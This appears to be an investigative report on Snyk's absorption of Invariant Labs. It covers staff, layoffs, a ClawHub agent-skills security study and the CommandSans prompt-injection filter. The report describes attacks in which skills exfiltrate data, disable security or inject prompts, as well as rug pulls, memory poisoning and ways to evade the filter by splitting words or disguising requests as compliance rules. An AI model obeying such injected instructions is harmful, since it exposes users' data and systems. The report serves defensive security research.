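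Snyk reports in the press release that 43% of developers run two or more AI coding environments at the same time, but in the blog post it reports that 80% run two or more. It may be counting only simultaneous use in the first figure and any use in the second, though it does not explain the difference.

Snyk analyzed skills separately, using data from early ADS customers. Nearly a quarter of their developers had at least one skill installed, with an average of 18 each. More than one in ten skills referred to outside software or to instructions hosted elsewhere. Someone who controls those instructions could carry out a rug pull by changing them after a company has checked the skill.

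### Whether Evo contains Invariant's code

The scanner is the clear case of reuse, because Snyk transferred the original project and connected it to Evo. Snyk also seems to develop and release the scanner together with Agent Behavior Governance. Snyk's installation guide gives the two a single version number, with releases such as 0.6.4 and 0.6.8, and the open-source scanner reached version 0.6.0 in August 2026. This evidence does not establish that the behavior checks use the Guardrails engine.

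The evidence for Guardrails is weaker. Agent Guard's fixed rules, detectors and trace analysis closely resemble it, and Snyk said at the time of the sale that Guardrails would improve its real-time defenses. Plushcap's *From Code to Agents*, an index of company blog posts, lists Beurer-Kellner as a co-author of the Agent Guard announcement, although Snyk's page now names only Huszcza. Beurer-Kellner's involvement would make it more likely that ideas from Guardrails went into the product, but the announcement does not mention Guardrails, Gateway or Explorer.

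Gateway's code is the least likely to have a large role, since hooks replace the proxy it provided. Reuse of Guardrails is plausible but undocumented. Snyk can build Invariant's code into a closed product without publishing the result.

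## The founders, the researchers and their papers at Snyk

At least five of the seven staff on Invariant's team page, including Marc Fischer and Luca Beurer-Kellner, worked for Snyk after the sale. Their names appear on two papers that list Snyk as their employer. *CommandSans* (2025), by Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes a defence against prompt injection, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, covers malicious agent skills. No known source reports that Fischer or Beurer-Kellner has left Snyk.

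### Who went to Snyk

| Person | Position at Invariant | Latest dated evidence of work at Snyk |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Fischer | Chief executive | CommandSans, October 2025 |
| Luca Beurer-Kellner | Chief technology officer | Skills report, February 2026 |
| Hemang Sarkar | Founding software engineer | Skills report, February 2026 |
| Marco Milanta | Research engineer | Skills report, February 2026 |
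| Kristian Bonde Nielsen | Software engineer | Skills report, February 2026 |
| Martin Vechev | Advisor | None |
| Florian Tramèr | Advisor | None |

Fischer's job at Snyk is the least clear, because no known source gives his title. In September 2025, three months after the sale, Invariant Labs still listed him as its chief executive, but companies often leave such listings unchanged. He is not an author of the skills report, but a manager might not sign a technical report.

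In a February 2026 post that SecuritySenses republished, Snyk called Beurer-Kellner a Staff Senior Engineer, which sounds like a senior technical role rather than an executive one. Snyk lists three blog posts under his name, dated from 22 December 2025 to 5 February 2026, and he is the contact for the skills report, with a Snyk email address. But in June 2026 he still said on his website that he worked on agent security "at Invariant". The same page lists papers from 2026, so he had updated it since the sale. He may have overlooked the sentence, or the team may still use the old name among themselves.

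There is no evidence that Vechev or Tramèr took a position at Snyk. Tramèr co-wrote a 2026 paper with Beurer-Kellner, but professors often write papers with company researchers without working for the company.

Snyk bought Invariant partly to strengthen Snyk Labs, but none of the 13 contributors named on the Snyk Labs website in July 2026 came from Invariant. However, one of the 13, Liran Tal, a director of developer relations, wrote the skills report with four former Invariant staff, so the list is a poor guide to who works with whom.

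### A new chief executive and fewer staff

Peter McKay, who led Snyk when it bought Invariant, announced in February 2026 that he would leave once the company had found a successor. The Stack reports that he wanted someone with "deep roots in product innovation and AI". Snyk's growth had slowed by then. Asplund (2026) estimates in *Snyk at $326M ARR growing 7% YoY* that annual recurring revenue rose only 7% in the year to February. In August 2026, AI Engineer's *Application and AI Security* listed Ken MacAskill as both interim chief executive and chief financial officer, so Snyk had apparently not found a permanent chief executive.

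The layoffs came on 24 June 2026, a year to the day after Snyk announced the Invariant purchase. Globes' *Snyk to lay off 90 employees* (2026) reported that about 90 people received an email about the job cuts that morning. On 1 October, Tech.eu's *Snyk laid off over 200 employees, revenues top $300M* (2026) put the number at over 200.

Adding the two figures together could count some people twice, and the higher one may include jobs lost in 2025. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Snyk Ltd. have?* estimates that Snyk's headcount fell by 158 during 2025, from 1,398 to 1,240, and by another 32 in the first half of 2026. Globes counted no round of cuts in 2025, since it called the June cuts the fourth round after three in 2022 and 2023. Some of the people who left in 2025 may have resigned.

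No source shows whether the June layoffs affected the Zurich team. Globes mentions offices in the United States and Israel but not Switzerland. Snyk released version 0.6.0 of the scanner in August, so somebody was still working on it after the layoffs.

### The study of 3,984 agent skills

The team's largest published study since the sale is the skills report of 5 February 2026. Most of its data comes from ClawHub, a public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. Snyk (2026) noted in a blog post that anyone with a text file and a week-old GitHub account could publish there. Daily uploads rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 in early February.

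Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned every skill on ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills in the skills.sh directory. They used the engine of MCP-Scan, which combines fixed rules with several language models that judge the text. The report's text mentions eight policies, but its tables list nine. This table gives the share of skills that each policy flagged:

| Policy | Severity | ClawHub | skills.sh top 100 | Confirmed malicious |
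|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Critical | 2.6% | 0% | 91% |
| Malicious code | Critical | 5.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Suspicious downloads | Critical | 10.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Careless handling of credentials | High | 7.1% | 5% | 63% |
| Passwords or keys in the text | High | 0.7% | 0% | 32% |
| Exposure to outside content | Medium | 17.7% | 9% | 54% |
| Unverifiable dependencies | Medium | 2.9% | 2% | 21% |
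| Direct access to money | Medium | 8.7% | 2% | 10% |
| Changes to system services | Medium | 7.6% | 3% | 39.5% |

Of the 3,984 skills, 534 (13.4%) had at least one critical issue and 1,467 (36.8%) had an issue of any severity. The researchers checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious. Eight of those were still available on ClawHub when the report came out.

Some of the malicious skills included set-up instructions to install a program from an outside site. Others contained a disguised command that sent the user's data to the attacker. A third group contained instructions to switch off security measures, often with no obvious benefit to whoever wrote the skill. All 76 contained malicious code patterns, and 91% also used prompt injection. The two work well together because injected text can get an agent to run code that a person would refuse to run.

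The 76 skills represent fewer than 76 attackers and fewer than 76 different attacks. The researchers counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under a new name or author separately. They found one party that had produced more than 40 skills on the same pattern.

The high and medium policies mostly flag risks in skills whose authors meant no harm. A skill that reads a public forum, for example, exposes the agent to anything strangers post there. The report's main example of an unverifiable dependency is a skill from the website Moltbook that runs every few hours and downloads its instructions again when there is a new version. Whoever runs the site could therefore carry out a rug pull on all the skill's users at once.

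### Snyk's headline

Snyk published a blog post about the study the same day, and in the headline it claimed prompt injection in 36% of skills and "1467 Malicious Payloads". Both claims are wrong, because the figures count skills with an issue of any kind, including harmless skills that fetch web pages or can make payments. The researchers found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills, or about 104, and confirmed 76 malicious payloads.

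The body of the post gives the correct totals but makes another error, giving 10.9% as the share of ClawHub skills with passwords or keys in the text. The report's figure is 0.7%, which fits its count of 34 such skills much better. The rate for suspicious downloads is 10.9%, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

In a second post that day, Snyk announced more than 280 "leaky" skills that expose keys and personal data. These seem to be one category from the same study rather than a further discovery, since the report's 7.1% figure for careless handling of credentials comes to about 283 skills.

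### How accurate the scanner is

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported that their critical detectors caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 popular skills from skills.sh, but neither figure is strong evidence that the detectors are accurate.

The confirmed cases came from skills that the scanner had already flagged. If it missed a malicious skill, nobody reviewed that skill, so it could not enter the test set. If ClawHub had 200 malicious skills and the scanner flagged only 76, the researchers would have confirmed those 76, and the scanner would have scored close to 100% on them despite missing the other 124. Measuring recall properly would require people to review a random sample of skills, including ones the scanner had passed.

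The false-alarm test is too small. If the scanner wrongly flagged 3% of harmless skills, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100. Across ClawHub, that rate would mean roughly 120 false alarms, which is a lot compared with the 534 skills with a critical issue. The test is also probably easy, because the most popular skills on a directory tend to be tidier than the average upload to an open marketplace.

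The researchers acknowledged that the results held only for their own test set and that they had no time to review every flagged skill. If the 76 are all among the 534, as the detection rates imply, 458 skills with a critical issue remain unconfirmed, some of which could be malicious and others false alarms. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues kept the counts but dropped both accuracy figures in a later version on Snyk's research site, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*.

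Koi Security, another security company, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, according to Grith. That is about 12%, compared with 2% in Snyk's study, so Snyk's count of 76 is best read as a minimum, though the two companies may have used different definitions or scanned at different times.

### CommandSans

The CommandSans paper of October 2025 addresses attacks in which an agent has already fetched a web page or email that contains an injection. Debeshee Das of ETH Zurich led the research during an internship at Snyk, working with Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Maximilian Baader.

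CommandSans deletes instructions meant for an AI system from a tool result and passes the rest to the agent. To find them, it labels each token (a word or part of a word) as part of such an instruction or not. Many existing defences instead classify the whole tool result as safe or malicious and stop the agent if they suspect an attack, so one false alarm can end a legitimate task. In one of the paper's examples, an email asks its recipient to post some documents and make a payment, then tells the recipient's email assistant to forward his bank statements. CommandSans should delete only the request to the assistant.

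The program doesn't have to determine whether an instruction is malicious, because a tool result should rarely need to contain instructions for the agent. This also made training data easier to find. Das and colleagues took 4,000 ordinary samples from two public datasets and had GPT-4 mark the instructions addressed to an AI. They checked 100 samples from each run by hand and found that fewer than 5% on average had wrong labels. They then trained XLM-RoBERTa, a small language model they chose because it can label text but cannot follow instructions. When they tried GPT-4 as the filter, it followed instructions in an attacker's email to leave certain passages alone.

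They also trained a second version, CommandSans*, on about 5,400 additional artificial tool results that contained injections. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No defence | CommandSans | CommandSans* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 34.7% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| AgentDojo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
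| BIPIA, GPT-4o | 57.1% | 13.8% | 26.5% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4 | 46.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| SEP | 68.3% | 8.8% | 5.7% |

The paper's main claim, a reduction in attacks of 7 to 19 times, comes from the three AgentDojo rows and applies to CommandSans*. The paper also describes the method as needing no prompt injection data, but that is true only of the first version, which achieved a smaller but still large reduction on AgentDojo, of four to six times.

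CommandSans* interfered little with ordinary work. When there was no attack, Claude completed four fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with it than without it, Gemini completed five fewer, and GPT-4o completed eight more. A conventional detector blocked every AgentDojo attack, but the three models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks with it.

Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, were not fully independent tests, because Das and colleagues measured their models on tool results from both during development. They also added training samples that resembled Agent Security Bench. The CommandSans figures for that benchmark are estimates that count an attack as successful if any part of an injection remains. BIPIA, InjecAgent and SEP are better evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar attacks, and the results there vary more. On BIPIA's programming questions, CommandSans barely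 helped, with attack success falling from 35.5% to 35.0%. It removed the malicious instructions but left the accompanying malicious code.

Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email agent, showing them which parts of each message the filter had removed. Attacks succeeded 34% of the time without the defence and about 3% with it. Most of the successful ones broke up words with punctuation so that the filter no longer recognised them. Retraining the filter stopped those, but the experts had no chance to devise new attacks against the retrained version. One attack still worked after retraining because it presented the attacker's request as a compliance rule rather than an instruction to the agent.

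This weakness could matter in business documents, which are full of real rules. Pai (2026), who proposes a competing method in *PARSE*, points out that nobody had tested CommandSans on injections disguised in professional language. Pai also hypothesizes that CommandSans might delete legitimate legal or financial wording.

Snyk has not documented using CommandSans in any product. Evo Agent Guard, which Snyk announced two months later, can also remove the dangerous part of what an agent handles, but this similarity does not show that the two are connected.

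### Skill-Inject and Trojan Hippo

Beurer-Kellner's list of publications includes two more papers from 2026. *Skill-Inject*, written with David Schmotz, Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko, measures how vulnerable agents are to attacks in skill files. It complements the ClawHub study, which counted malicious skills but did not test how often agents would obey them. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko had argued in a 2025 paper that skills make prompt injection very simple. Beurer-Kellner is the only one of the four with a documented job at Snyk.

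*Trojan Hippo* is about attacks that steal data through the memory an agent keeps between conversations. Text an attacker plants in that memory can influence what the agent does in a later conversation, after the original web page or email is gone. Das is the first author, and the co-authors are Julien Piet, Darya Kaviani, Beurer-Kellner, Tramèr and David Wagner. Beurer-Kellner was at Snyk, and Das had been an intern there.

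### Where the team publishes

Before the sale, the team published on Invariant's blog and at academic conferences. It posted six articles on the blog between July and December 2024, on subjects including the failures of web agents and the release of AgentDojo, which also appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. The team also published its 2025 findings on tool poisoning and GitHub on the company's site.

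Since the sale, the team has published its work on Snyk's blog and research site and in papers with outside academics. Beurer-Kellner's list of papers names a conference or workshop for every one from 2022 to 2024 but for none of the five from 2025 and 2026. Some may still be under review, and the skills study, a company technical report, may never have been meant for a conference.

Like Invariant before it, Snyk uses the research to promote its tools. Its post on the skills study recommends the free scanner first and then Evo.
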